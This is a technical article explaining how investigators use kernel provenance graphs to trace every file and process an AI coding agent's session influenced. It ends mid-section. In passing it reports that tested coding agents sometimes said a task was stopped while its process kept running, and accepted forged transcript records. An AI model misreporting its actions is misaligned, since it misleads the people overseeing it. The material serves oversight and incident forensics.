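# Forward tracking: finding every file and process an AI agent's session affected

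## What a blast radius is and what a provenance graph records

Forward tracking is a computer forensics technique for finding how far the effects of a program's actions have spread. An investigator picks a starting point, such as a suspicious process, and follows the operating system's event records forward in time, from a process to the files it wrote and from those files to the processes that read them. This produces a list of everything the starting point may have influenced. Security researchers developed the technique in the early 2000s to investigate computer break-ins. It also applies to AI agents that run commands on real machines, where the search starts from the agent's session. Everything the session influenced is its blast radius.

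Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to correct a tax rate in a payroll program. The agent runs one shell command that edits one source file, `tax.c`, and the session ends at 14:05. A build service has been running for weeks and checks for changed source files every ten minutes. At 14:10 it compiles the file into a new payroll program. At 02:00 a backup job copies the source folder and the new program to an archive on another server. The next morning someone notices that the agent entered the wrong rate.

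The developer has to check the source file, the compiled program, any payslips the program has produced since, and the archive, because restoring from it would bring the wrong rate back. The previous night's archive is fine, and so are the hundreds of other source files that the agent could have edited but didn't.

### Actual reach and permitted reach

Forward tracking estimates what a session actually influenced. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) uses "blast radius" in this sense for groups of cooperating agents, where one agent's faulty output can spread to others even when no agent exceeds its permissions. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for keeping evidence of agent runs. The system's blast-radius query likewise returns the later runs that a faulty input or model version affected.

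Security engineers also use "blast radius" for what an agent has permission to touch. Microsoft warns in its guidance on agent identities that broad permissions increase an agent's blast radius. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) formally defines the "maximal blast radius" as the resources inside an agent's authorized scope whose assigned risk still fits the agent's remaining risk budget. Some of the work that *SoK* (2025) reviews similarly measures an action's impact as every resource that a subject can access in a permission graph.

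The blast radius and the set of things the agent had permission to access overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose the agent could write to all 40,000 files in the developer's home folder but changed only one. The backup job, using its own permissions, then copied the wrong rate to the backup archive, which is on a server where the agent has no account. So an investigator can't find the blast radius by crossing items off the permission list.

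Permitted reach is still useful before a session, when someone is deciding what to grant. Muruaga proves that if each agent passes on only a narrowed version of its own scope and inherits the risk budget already spent, the permitted set never grows along the delegation chain. But the build service isn't on that chain, because it gets no permissions from the agent.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

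The agent's record of its own tool calls is the natural place to look first. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can export an event when a tool call finishes, with the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of the input and the result. If an administrator turns on a further setting, the event also includes the full text of a shell command. The event has no field for the processes that command started, the files those processes wrote, or the programs that later read those files.

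Claude Code also keeps snapshots of edited files so that a user can undo changes. According to Anthropic, these cover edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, and they usually leave out edits by subagents, the helper agents that a session starts. In the payroll example the agent used a shell command, so the snapshots would miss even `tax.c`.

Distributed tracing closes part of the gap. With tracing on, Claude Code's shell subprocesses inherit a trace identifier, and those that read it can attach their own records to the agent's. But the build service started weeks earlier, so it didn't inherit the identifier, and `tax.c` doesn't contain one.

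In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a chain much like the payroll one. An agent's script wrote a temporary file, a second command renamed it, and an independent monitoring script on the same machine then started a process that read the renamed file. Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from inside an agent's application, recorded the agent's actions but did not link them to the later read. Agent-Warden, which records events in the operating system's kernel, was tested with two storage designs on two kinds of machine, and it recovered the complete chain in all 30 runs of each combination. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but because the researchers designed the chain and knew what the graph should look like, it is rather weak evidence of how well the tool would work on a busy server.

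A kernel monitor can miss some of a session's effects if it only watches the agent's own process tree. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses kernel events to see what a shell command does, because application-level tracing misses this. But its filter keeps only events from the agent and the processes it started, directly or indirectly. On the payroll machine, that filter would keep the edit and discard the build.

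A tool-call log can list too much as well as too little. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a shell command in an agent's log doesn't prove that the corresponding process ran. The investigator therefore needs an independent record of events on the machine.

### Nodes and edges

A provenance graph organizes those events. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files, filenames and sockets (the endpoints of network connections). Its edges are timed system events that let one node influence another. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an event by the subject that acts, the object it acts on, the time and the operation. Two nodes can have many edges between them, such as one for each time a process wrote to a file.

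*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes an event's influence as a dependency with a source, a sink and a time interval. The sink is the node that the event may have changed. The table lists the main kinds of dependency. Two of the names are Unix terms. A process uses fork to create another process and exec to load a program into itself.

| Event | Edge, from source to sink | Payroll example |
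|---|---|---|
| Fork | Parent process → child process | The agent starts a shell |
| Exec | Program file → process | The shell's child loads the editing program `sed` |
| Write | Process → file | `sed` writes the new text |
| Rename | Process → filename | `sed` gives the new file the name `tax.c` |
| Open by name | Filename → process | The build service looks up `tax.c` |
| Read | File → process | The build service reads the text |
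| Send | Process → socket | The backup job sends its copy |
| Receive | Socket → process | The archive server takes the copy in |

To follow influence from one machine to another, the investigator has to match each send with its receive. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues, 2005) matched them using each packet's source address, destination address and sequence number. This method only works between machines the investigator administers, because both ends need to keep records.

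Influence runs from the process to the file in a write and from the file to the process in a read. Cui and colleagues therefore draw the edge (*u*, *v*) when process *u* writes to file *v*, and (*v*, *u*) when *u* reads *v*. The direction of the read edge is easy to get wrong because an event log shows both reads and writes as a process acting on a file.

The reversal matters because a search can only continue where one edge ends and another begins. According to Li and colleagues, an event (*u*₂, *v*₂, *t*₂) may depend on another event (*u*₁, *v*₁, *t*₁) if *v*₁ = *u*₂ and *t*₁ < *t*₂. In the order of influence, the edit and the build are the edges (`sed`, `tax.c`) and (`tax.c`, build service), which meet at `tax.c`. If the investigator leaves both in the order of the log, with the acting process first, the second becomes (build service, `tax.c`), so the edges no longer join and the search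 stops at the source file. The search would also wrongly list every file that the agent only read.

In King and Chen's example of the time condition, a process that reads a file at time 10 doesn't depend on anything another process writes to it later. The payroll case excludes the previous night's archive for the same reason, even though the backup job also read a file called `tax.c` that night.

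### Identities that last

A provenance graph's accuracy depends on how it tells nodes apart, and names are a poor way to do it. When `sed` edits a file in place, it writes the new text to a new file under a temporary name, then renames that file over the old one. An investigator who identifies files by name sees a write to something like `sedK3x9` and the build service's read of `tax.c`, but not that they involve the same file.

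Identifying files by name can also create false connections. Suppose a code editor opened the old `tax.c` before the session and kept reading it after the rename. On a Unix system, the editor still gets the old text because it still has the old file open. A graph with a single node for the name `tax.c` would connect the agent to an editor that never read the agent's change.

King and Chen therefore represent the file and the filename as separate nodes. They identify a file by its device, inode number and version number. The filesystem assigns the inode number, which stays the same when the file is renamed. They include the device because inode numbers are unique only within one device, and the version because the filesystem can reuse a deleted file's inode number. They identify a filename by its full path. Keeping the nodes separate also handles a file with two names, since a write through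 one name changes what a process reads through the other.

Process numbers are also reused. If the agent's shell was process 4107, the kernel may give that number to a mail program that night, and a graph that identifies processes by number alone would treat the two as one. King and Chen add a version number here too. Adding the process's start time would also distinguish them.

A tracker that works while the machine is running can instead attach its information to the kernel's own object for the process or file, as Cui and colleagues do in one of their two designs. When a process ends, the kernel removes the attached information with it, so a later process with the same number does not inherit it. Information attached to a file lasts only as long as the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory. The kernel may drop the inode when memory is short, and always loses it at a reboot. If either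 happened before 02:00, the tracker would no longer connect the backup job's read to the agent.

### Searching the graph

Forward tracking searches such a graph for everything that a starting node may have influenced afterwards. A search from the agent's session reaches `tax.c`, the build service, the payroll program and the archive. Backward tracking searches for everything that may have influenced a given node before a given time. A search from a wrong payslip leads to the payroll program, the source file and eventually the agent. According to *After the Breach* (Rao, 2024), investigators usually use backward tracking to find the root cause and forward tracking to find the scope.

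King and colleagues extended BackTracker, an earlier tool that searched backward, to search forward as well. In their example, an attacker replaces `/bin/ls`, the program that lists files, with one that sends users' private files to a collection site. Once an administrator discovers the replacement, forward tracking shows which users' files leaked.

The search marks a node when influence from the session may have reached it. It marks the build service as of 14:10, when the service reads `tax.c`. Security papers usually call this mark "taint". Every marked node is called a descendant of the session, even if it is a program that the agent never started.

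A mark shows only that a file or process could have been affected. After reading `tax.c`, the build service might write the current time to a status file, and that file would get a mark even though no tax rate went into it. The edge that carried the mark is a false dependency. Li and colleagues note that the method inherently produces such edges, because two events can satisfy the condition on nodes and times without any data or control passing between them.

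Precision and recall measure how close the list comes to the true blast radius. Precision is the share of listed items that the session influenced, and recall is the share of influenced items that the search listed. If a session influenced 8 files and the search lists 12, of which 6 are right, precision is 50% and recall is 75%. Someone wastes time checking the 6 wrong entries, and the 2 missed files may still contain the wrong tax rate.

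### Where the event records come from

Most operating systems can already produce the records. Linux has an audit system that logs system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel to do things like open a file or start a process. Windows has a comparable system, Event Tracing for Windows.

A newer source is eBPF, which loads small programs into the Linux kernel. The kernel checks them for safety and runs them whenever a chosen event occurs. Cui and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.2–3.5% on a synthetic workload of processes and file operations. Their prototype doesn't yet record when a process maps a file into memory instead of using an ordinary read call. If a compiler loaded its source code that way, the graph would have no edge between the source file and the compiler.

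Companies are more likely to have records from endpoint detection and response products, the security software on staff laptops and servers. These records are much less detailed. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026) found that one such product, Carbon Black Cloud, logs when a process opens a file, but not the individual reads and writes or when the access ends.

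They show the effect with a small example. Process 1 writes file A and then reads file B, after which process 2 reads file A. Nothing from B can have reached process 2, because process 1 had finished writing to A before it read B. But the product's log shows only that process 1 opened both files for reading and writing. From the log, process 1 could have written to A again after reading B, so the investigator has to assume it did, which falsely connects B to process 2.

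That error makes the list too long, but gaps in other products' records could make it too short. Liu and colleagues found 58 kinds of file-written event in CrowdStrike's records and apparently no event for reading a file. With those records alone, an investigator could see the agent's edit and the new payroll program but would have no read event to connect them.

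## Finding the session root, and tracing back to it from a damaged file

Forward tracking starts from a session root, which consists of a start time and the process or processes from which everything the agent did in that session descends. If the developer remembers asking for the tax change, the investigator knows which session to examine and only has to decide which processes make up its root. In other cases, the investigator knows only that the payroll program produces wrong payslips and has to work backward from the program to the session.

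### Choosing the root of a known session

A coding agent is an ordinary program that starts other programs. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model outputs a tool call, the agent's software starts a new process to run it, and the result goes back to the model. The investigator can start from the agent's main process, from the shell that ran one command, or from a boundary around the whole session. That boundary may be a container, which gives a set of processes its own view of files and process numbers, or a control group, which Linux uses to limit the memory and processor time of a process and its children.

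| Root | What it can miss | What it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's main process | Helpers that were already running, if the log lacks the agent's requests to them | Other sessions in the same process |
| Shell for one command | The agent's other commands, and edits it makes without a shell | Little, if it is the right shell |
| Container or control group | Helpers outside the boundary | Setup work, and earlier sessions in the same container |
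| Tool server | Whatever the agent did without that server | Work the server did for other sessions |

For the payroll mistake, the main process is a good choice of root. The investigator should pair it with the session's start time, since the same process may have worked on something else earlier. If the developer closed the agent and resumed the session the next day, the session ran in two main processes, and the root must include both.

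The agent's log doesn't reliably show when a session stopped acting. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper instead of the process doing the work. An agent can therefore report that it has stopped a task while the process keeps running. A search that ignored everything after 14:05 would miss anything such a process wrote later.

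A program can also start a child, detach it from the terminal session and exit. Cui and colleagues describe this as a way for malicious code to cut the link between parent and child. Linux then gives the orphaned child a new parent, so a list of running processes no longer connects it to the agent. The logged fork events still show the connection, provided that logging began before the forks. A control group also helps, because detaching a process from a terminal doesn't remove it from its control group.

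Scheduled jobs have no such chain of forks. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent writes a script and adds it to the job list for cron, the system's scheduler. An hour later, after the agent has exited, cron reads the list and runs the script. The agent's process tree doesn't contain the script's process, but forward tracking reaches it through the files. The investigator therefore doesn't need to include cron in the root, and including it would pull in every scheduled job on the machine.

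A container makes the cleanest root if each session gets its own. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran each session in a new Docker container with its own tracer. In 10 trials with three sessions running at once, they recorded 8,240 events, and no session's log contained an event tagged as another's. The design almost guarantees this result, because no process outside a container can descend from the process where its tracer starts. The paper lists three situations the method doesn't cover: agents that run on a shared machine without a wrapper, long-running agents that started before the tracer, and agents built into code editors or desktop programs. Many agents on developers' laptops probably fall into these groups.

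AgentCgroup's design gives each tool call its own control group to limit memory. These groups could also serve as roots for single calls, but they aren't always available. *TideSand* (2026), a system for running many agent sandboxes on one machine, adapted the controller but couldn't create per-call groups because of how its containers start commands. It used one group for the whole sandbox instead.

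#### Shared tool servers and sub-agents

Tool servers are separate programs that give agents access to things like databases and web services, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. If the agent starts its own server, the server is a child of the agent's main process and needs no special treatment. Suppose instead that the payroll team runs one database tool server for all its agents, and it has been up for a week. A search from the agent's main process still reaches the server if the log records the agent's request being sent and received. From then on, the search counts everything the server does as influenced by the session, including updates it makes for a colleague's agent. Excluding the server would also leave out the session's own database changes.

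The account the server runs under won't separate the two agents' work. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes servers that, once authorized, carry out later operations under the same authorization, whichever agent requested them. An identifier attached to each request would work better. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes passing a stable identifier for each agent action through execution, so that an investigator can match kernel records to the agent's decisions. Without such an identifier, it is safest to include the server from the session's first request onward and check its later work by hand.

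Sub-agents can be just as hard to separate, because several may share one process. Wong and Chen ran their tool ExecWeave on AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together, and all three references from agents to processes led to the same process. An investigator can't tell from a kernel record of a write by that process which agent was responsible. If the agents' log records which agent issued each command, the investigator can use the shells that ran an agent's commands as that agent's roots.

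Even then, sub-agents that work in the same folder affect one another. When Zheng and colleagues used their monitor, AgentSight, to watch six sub-agents working on one code repository, competition for file locks sometimes delayed the agents doing frontend work and testing. Treating the whole group as one session is usually more sensible.

### Connecting a logged tool call to a process

To start from a single command, such as the `sed` command on `tax.c` at 14:03, an investigator has to match its line in the agent's log to the process that ran it.

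ExecWeave searches the operating system's records for that process, starting when the agent issued the command. The search window ends after three seconds by default, or sooner if the log shows that the call finished or that the agent issued another command. If exactly one process in the window has a matching program name or arguments, ExecWeave links it to the tool call and labels the link as an inference, not proof of cause. If several match, it makes no link, so the investigator might get no answer if a test script happened to start another `sed` in the same three seconds.

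Wong and Chen tested this rule on artificial event records for which they knew the right answer. When several processes matched a command, ExecWeave correctly made no link, while a version that had to pick the nearest process made false links. They then removed the true process from the records and left one wrong process that matched the command. ExecWeave could link the command to that process, because the records don't show whether a single match is the right process or just the only one the collector recorded. A much simpler rule, which matched only the program's path, did equally well on these tests.

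In practice, ExecWeave's portable collector, which runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, can miss short-lived processes because it only checks at intervals to see what is running. When Wong and Chen started child processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, the collector caught 18 of 30 when checking every 20 milliseconds and none when checking every 500. A `sed` edit to a small source file takes only milliseconds, so the collector is likely to miss the process that changed `tax.c`.

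The collector also slows down the jobs it monitors. Wong and Chen timed three jobs that involved many files and child processes, with and without it. The median increase in running time was 408.8% for the shortest job, which normally took about 0.09 seconds, 85.2% for the middle one and 62.3% for the longest, which normally took about 4 seconds. Startup time probably explains part of the first figure, but even a 62.3% increase is a lot to add to every session. The collector's file notifications also don't identify the process that changed a file, so they can't provide the process-to-file edges that forward tracking needs. On Linux, ExecWeave can get this information by using the system-call tracer strace instead.

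AgentSight links system actions to an agent using three kinds of evidence: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100–500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether filenames, web addresses or commands in the response also appear in the system call. A second language model then interprets the resulting trace. AgentSight collects kernel events as they happen, so it doesn't rely on periodic checks to detect processes. It added an average of 2.9% to running time across three developer tasks. Zheng and colleagues evaluated the links through case studies and didn't measure how often they were wrong.

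ExecWeave's caution makes sense for finding a root, because a wrong link starts the search from an unrelated process and may make the whole list wrong. If there is no link, the investigator can still start from the agent's main process, though the list will be longer than necessary.

AgentLoupe reads the agent's traffic with the model before it's encrypted and gives each interaction a label in the kernel, so no matching is needed afterward. Child processes inherit the label, files receive it when a labeled process writes to them, and processes that later open those files receive it too. In the cron example, the labels connected the scheduled script to the model interaction that had produced it. An investigator can also start from one request instead of a whole session. Bao and colleagues measured slowdowns of 4.5–8.0% on three tasks, but they tested the tracing on only two attacks and haven't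 measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

Any method that starts from the agent's saved log also depends on the log being genuine. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged transcript record as a user message when they resumed a session. If the log and the kernel's records disagree about what ran, the investigator should trust the kernel's.

### Tracing back from a damaged file

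When nobody knows which session did the damage, the investigation starts from the suspicious event or object that someone noticed, called the point of interest. King and Chen's tool BackTracker works backward from there.

BackTracker reads the event log backward from the end and builds a graph of relevant objects. Each object has a time threshold, which is the latest time at which an event could still matter for it. At first the graph contains only the point of interest, and its threshold is the earliest time at which the administrator knows that something was wrong with it. If an event's sink is in the graph and the event happened before the sink's threshold, BackTracker adds the event's source to the graph and sets the source's threshold to the time of the event.

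Suppose the developer knows that the payroll program was wrong by 09:00. Leaving out filenames and unrelated events, the search goes like this:

| Event, newest first | What BackTracker does |
|---|---|
| 02:00, payroll program → backup job | Skips it, because the backup job isn't in the graph |
| 14:20, `invoice.c` → build service | Skips it, because the build service isn't in the graph yet |
| 14:11, build service → payroll program | Adds the build service, threshold 14:11 |
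| 14:10, `tax.c` → build service | Adds `tax.c`, threshold 14:10 |
| 14:03, `sed` → `tax.c` | Adds `sed`, threshold 14:03 |
| 14:03, shell → `sed` | Adds the shell, threshold 14:03 |
| 14:02, agent → shell | Adds the agent, threshold 14:02 |

The build service finished writing the payroll program before it read `invoice.c`, so `invoice.c` can't be the cause. Reading the log backward excludes that file automatically.

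Some events last for a while, so BackTracker has to compare a period of time with the threshold. If a process may have affected an object at any time from *x* to *y*, and the object's threshold is *t*, BackTracker adds the process to the graph if *x* < *t* and sets the process's threshold to the smaller of *t* and *y*. Suppose a code formatter had `tax.c` mapped into its memory, with write permission, from 14:06 to 14:30, and the threshold for `tax.c` is 14:10. The formatter could have changed the file before 14:10, so BackTracker adds it. Its threshold is also 14:10, because nothing that reached the formatter later could have affected the build.

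The search continues past the agent to the terminal that started it and the files the agent read. The build service has been running for weeks, so the graph also includes every source file it read before 14:11 and whatever changed those files. The investigator has to recognize the agent's main process in this graph.

### Making the backward graph readable

King and Chen use five rules to shrink the graph:

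- Ignore particular files that connect almost everything, such as the shell's command history, which every new shell reads.
- Ignore kinds of event that give one object little control over another.
- Hide files that processes read but nobody changed during the period.
- Hide helper processes that take input only from their parent and from unchanged files, and return a result to the parent.
- Trace back from several points of interest and keep only what their graphs share.

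Ignoring certain files or kinds of event can remove a real link between the point of interest and the cause. Hiding unchanged files is safer, and in the payroll case it would remove the hundreds of source files that nobody had edited. If the developer found a second damaged file, intersecting the two files' graphs would help, since a session that damaged both files would appear in both graphs.

To test BackTracker, King and Chen set up a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine that attracts real attackers. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from a modified login program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events. Hiding unchanged files left 575 objects. Also ignoring four noisy files and hiding helper processes left 24 objects and 28 events. The remaining graph showed that the attacker came in through the web server and downloaded the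 malicious software.

The same settings reduced the graphs for two other real attacks to 20 and 28 objects. King and Chen worked out these settings while examining the first attack, so the other two are the better test, but two attacks are a small sample.

BackTracker's often-quoted overhead, a 9% slowdown and 1.2 GB of compressed log a day, comes from an attack that King and Chen staged on a machine they kept busy with a web-server benchmark and repeated Linux kernel builds. During the real attacks, the machine was mostly idle, the slowdown was about zero, and the log grew by at most 0.017 GB a day. A build server running many coding agents is probably more like the busy machine.

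A backward search can also stop too early. King and Chen give the example of an intruder who steals a password, leaves, and later logs in with it. The search reaches the later login but can't connect it to the theft, because the intruder carried the password in their head, outside the machine.

### Letting language models steer the search

BackTracker follows every dependency that its rules allow. Two systems from 2026 use language models to decide which ones are worth following.

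*Minos* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several model-driven agents. A planner predicts the attacker's earlier actions and describes the events to look for. A query agent turns this description into a database query and counts the matches before retrieving them. If there are more than 50, the planner must narrow the request, for instance to a shorter period. For each event, one model generates the case that it is malicious, another generates the case that it is harmless, and a third classifies it. A memory agent keeps a summary of the attack and a list of the stages found so far, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. The search ends when the planner marks the attacker's point of entry as found, when 20 rounds add nothing new, or after 75 rounds.

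On 14 attack scenarios from public datasets, Minos found 92% of the true attack events on average (recall), and 64% of the events it listed were correct (precision). DepImpact, an earlier tool that scores events and passes the scores backward through the graph, had 66% recall and 24% precision. A single language model with the same search tools had 40% recall and 15% precision. Minos took about 21 minutes per scenario while DepImpact took seconds, but that is acceptable if the alternative is hours of manual work.

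Minos's precision depended heavily on the list of attack stages. Without the list, precision fell from 64% to 28% as the search followed unrelated activity. The list also caused Minos's worst result, in a scenario where one technique belonged to several stages and Minos stopped early after finding only 75% of the events. This reliance on attack stages makes it doubtful that Minos would work on ordinary agent mistakes. A coding agent that enters the wrong tax rate doesn't break in or steal credentials, so its actions won't form a sequence of attack stages.

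*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on missing records. The researchers worked with the security team of a large internet company. SherAgent's language model fills in database query templates, chooses at most three results to follow and records the investigation as a tree so that it can return to an earlier branch. If a query finds nothing, the model broadens it, for example by dropping the file extension or searching for the file's folder.

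One SherAgent case began with an alert that Python had contacted a malicious address. The log had no record of Python reading a script, so an ordinary backward search would have stopped there. But the command line contained the script's name, which SherAgent used to find that someone had renamed the script from a text document. It then broadened the search to the document's folder and found the downloaded archive that the document came from.

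Li and colleagues tested SherAgent on 175 cases that human analysts could solve, 125 of which had missing records. SherAgent found the attacker's point of entry in 92.2% of the cases, averaged over three runs. The company's existing language-model tool found it in 61.1%, and DepImpact in 28.5%.

DepImpact's overall score is low because it found the entry point in all 50 cases with complete records but in none of the others. Li and colleagues counted an older tool as successful even if it also named wrong entry points, so DepImpact's correct answers may also have included wrong ones. Still, if the payroll machine has complete logs, a conventional backward search may be enough to find the root. SherAgent's main advantage is in cases where the logs have gaps.

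SherAgent has also handled 53,849 alerts in daily use, and security staff judged more than 96% of 980 sampled results correct. An investigation cost about $0.10 and took about three minutes. Most failures (61.8%) happened because the company had already deleted the old logs. A team that wants to trace damage back to an agent has to keep its logs for longer than the damage is likely to go unnoticed.

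SherAgent can bridge a gap with an edge it labels a "potential correlation", which is a guess based on names and context. Before using a root found this way, the investigator should look for other evidence that connects it to the damaged file. The tests of both systems covered only attacks, so their success rates may not hold for accidental damage by an agent.

### Switching direction at the root

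Once the investigator has found the root, the forward search should start there, not at the damaged file. King and Chen recommend tracing back to the source of an intrusion, then forward from the source to find what else it affected. Taser, a 2005 system for recovering from intrusions, likewise finds the source in a tracing phase before it works forward.

A forward search from the payroll program would find the payslips and the archived copy of the program. It would miss `tax.c` and its archived copy, because the program was built from `tax.c` and influenced neither file. If someone replaced only the program, the wrong rate would return the next time the build service compiled it. A forward search from the agent's main process at the start of the session would find all of these files, along with any others the agent changed that nobody has noticed yet.

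## The forward pass, step by step

Once an investigator has a session root, the forward search takes only a few lines of code. It goes through the recorded events and gives each node it reaches a marking time, which is the earliest time the session could have influenced that node. The root's marking time is the start of the session.

The log needs some preparation first. The investigator turns each entry into a dependency, from source to target, and drops any calls that failed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *ZEBRA*, a system for searching audit logs and tracking through them, do this because failed calls create false dependencies. Cui and colleagues likewise pass a mark on only after a read or write has transferred some data. With the events in time order, the search runs like this:

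```
marked_at[root] = start of session
for each event, in time order:
    if event.source is marked and event.end > marked_at[event.source]:
        t = later of event.start and marked_at[event.source]
        if event.target is unmarked or t < marked_at[event.target]:
            marked_at[event.target] = t
            reached_by[event.target] = event
```

An event that ended before influence reached its source can't have passed that influence on, so the search skips it. Otherwise, influence can pass to the target once the event has started and the source has a mark, so the target gets the later of those two times. The last line records the event behind each mark. The investigator can follow these records back to the root to explain why any file is on the list.

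Influence may reach a node many times, but the search only needs the earliest time. Any event that could carry influence away from a file marked at 14:10 could also carry it away from a file marked at 14:03. *Beer Path Problems in Temporal Graphs* (D'Ascenzo, Italiano and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that a traveler following a timetable who reaches a stop later than necessary can switch to the earliest route to that stop and leave the rest of the journey unchanged.

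### A ten-event example

A small event log is easier to check by hand than the payroll case. In this one, agent A starts a shell, S, which changes a shared source file, `utils.py`, and writes a log file, L. The same machine also runs an editor, E, a build service, B, and a backup program, K. Each event happens at a single moment, and the session starts at t0.

| Time | Event | Dependency | Source's marking time | Result |
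|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A starts S | A → S | t0 | Marks S at t1 |
| t2 | E reads `utils.py` | `utils.py` → E | None | No mark |
| t3 | S writes `utils.py` | S → `utils.py` | t1 | Marks `utils.py` at t3 |
| t4 | B reads `utils.py` | `utils.py` → B | t3 | Marks B at t4 |
| t5 | B writes `app.bin` | B → `app.bin` | t4 | Marks `app.bin` at t5 |
| t6 | S writes L | S → L | t1 | Marks L at t6 |
| t7 | K reads L | L → K | t6 | Marks K at t7 |
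| t8 | K writes `archive.tar` | K → `archive.tar` | t7 | Marks `archive.tar` at t8 |
| t9 | E writes `notes.md` | E → `notes.md` | None | No mark |
| t10 | B writes `other.bin` | B → `other.bin` | t4 | Marks `other.bin` at t10 |

The session has eight descendants. The editor and `notes.md` are not among them, because the editor read `utils.py` before the agent changed it. A search that ignored time would find ten descendants, because it would follow the edges from `utils.py` to the editor and from the editor to `notes.md`. `other.bin` is one of the eight, although it belongs to another project and is a false dependency.

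The `reached_by` records show that K wrote `archive.tar` after reading L, which S had written. The archive may therefore contain the agent's log output, but nothing in these ten events suggests that it contains the changed source file, which matters to someone deciding whether to delete the archive.

In a scan like this one, where events are instantaneous and in order, the first mark a node gets is always the earliest. A yes-or-no mark would work as well as a time. Cui and colleagues' tracker, Agent-Warden, can use such a mark because it handles events as they happen. They write the marks as a row of zeros and ones, *τ*, with one entry for each node. An event is a matrix *C* with a 1 in the source's row and the target's column, and zeros everywhere else. One step of the scan is then

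*τ* ← *τ* ∨ *τC*

where ∨ means "or". At t3, *τC* has a 1 for `utils.py` because S already has a mark. At t2 it is all zeros because `utils.py` doesn't have one yet.

The order of two events is unclear when they have the same timestamp. Suppose the log records only whole milliseconds, and B reads `utils.py` in the same millisecond that S writes it. Li and colleagues require the first event to be strictly earlier, which would exclude B, while D'Ascenzo and colleagues allow equal times. Allowing them is safer if missing a damaged file is worse than checking an extra one. However, the log might list the read before the write, so the scan has to repeat each group of events with the same timestamp until no marks change. King and Chen avoid the problem by measuring time with a counter that increases with each event.

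The search can also start from several nodes. If a session ran in two main processes, the investigator gives each its own start time and runs the scan once. D'Ascenzo and colleagues' version allows any number of starting points and still reads each event once. But if the scan covers several sessions, the investigator needs separate marks for each session to tell which ones affected a file.

### Searching outward from the root

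The full scan reads every event since the session began, and on a busy machine most of those events have nothing to do with the agent. The alternative is to build an index that lists each node's outgoing events by time, then search outward from the root:

```
put the root in the queue
while the queue is not empty:
    take out the node s with the earliest marking time
    for each event from s that ends after marked_at[s]:
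        apply the marking rule to the event's target
        if this set or lowered the target's marking time:
            put the target in the queue
```

In the ten-event log, this search examines eight events, one for each descendant. It skips the editor's read at t2 because `utils.py` got its mark later, and it never looks up the editor's own events.

#### Why a "visited" flag isn't enough

Ordinary graph searches mark each node as visited and skip it if they reach it again. In forward tracking, that can miss descendants, because the search doesn't necessarily reach events in time order.

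Suppose the log has an eleventh event, in which agent A sends a status request directly to the build service, B. A breadth-first search examines all the root's neighbors before going further, so it first reaches B through this request and marks it at t11. It finds nothing from there because B has no later events. The search then reaches B again through `utils.py`, at the earlier time t4. If it keeps only a "visited" flag, it ignores this second arrival and never finds `app.bin` or `other.bin`. The list shrinks from eight descendants to six, even though the session had more contact with the build service. Ignoring times would bring those two files back, but it would also bring back the editor and `notes.md`.

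*Temporal Graph Traversals* (Huang, Cheng and Wu, 2014) describes a similar case. One node reaches a second node directly at time 7 and by a two-step route at time 3, but the second node's only onward connection occurs too early for the direct route. The paper's search therefore revisits a node if it finds a route that arrives earlier.

When B's marking time falls from t11 to t4, the second visit only needs to follow B's events that started before t11 and ended after t4. The first visit already set the right time for the targets of events that started later. If all events are instantaneous, the search follows each one at most once, and Huang and colleagues show that the total work is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of events.

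The pseudocode avoids second visits by always taking the node with the earliest marking time from the queue. The search expands S at t1 and then `utils.py` at t3, which lowers B's time from t11 to t4 before the search has looked at any of B's events. Following an event never produces a time earlier than its source's marking time, so once a node leaves the queue, no route found later can give it an earlier time. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm uses the same reasoning, with distances instead of times.

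D'Ascenzo and colleagues add a shortcut for searches that only have to list descendants. If a process wrote to the same log file 10,000 times after its marking time, only the first of those writes can determine when the log file gets its mark, so the search can skip the other 9,999. A search that has to show every connection must still include them.

#### How many events each method examines

These counts are for the original ten-event log and assume that events are instantaneous.

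| Method | Events examined in the example | Events examined in general |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 10 | Every event since the session began |
| Outward search with second visits | 8 | Each event that leaves a descendant after its marking time, once |
| Outward search, earliest node first | 8 | The same, with no second visits |
| Earliest node first, with the shortcut | 8 | At most one for each pair of source and target |

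The difference is much larger in a real log. King and Chen staged an attack on a busy machine and logged 55.9 million events. Their first program scanned the whole log, which took three hours, mostly spent on irrelevant events. A version that looked up events in a database took 26 seconds.

This was a backward search, and its graph had only 717 objects and 3,387 events before filtering. King and colleagues report the same 26 seconds for their 2005 system and explain that the time depends on the size of the final graph, not the log. A forward search with hundreds of thousands of descendants would take much longer. If most of the machine's activity descends from the session, a full scan may be just as fast and doesn't need an index.

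#### Step limits and node versions

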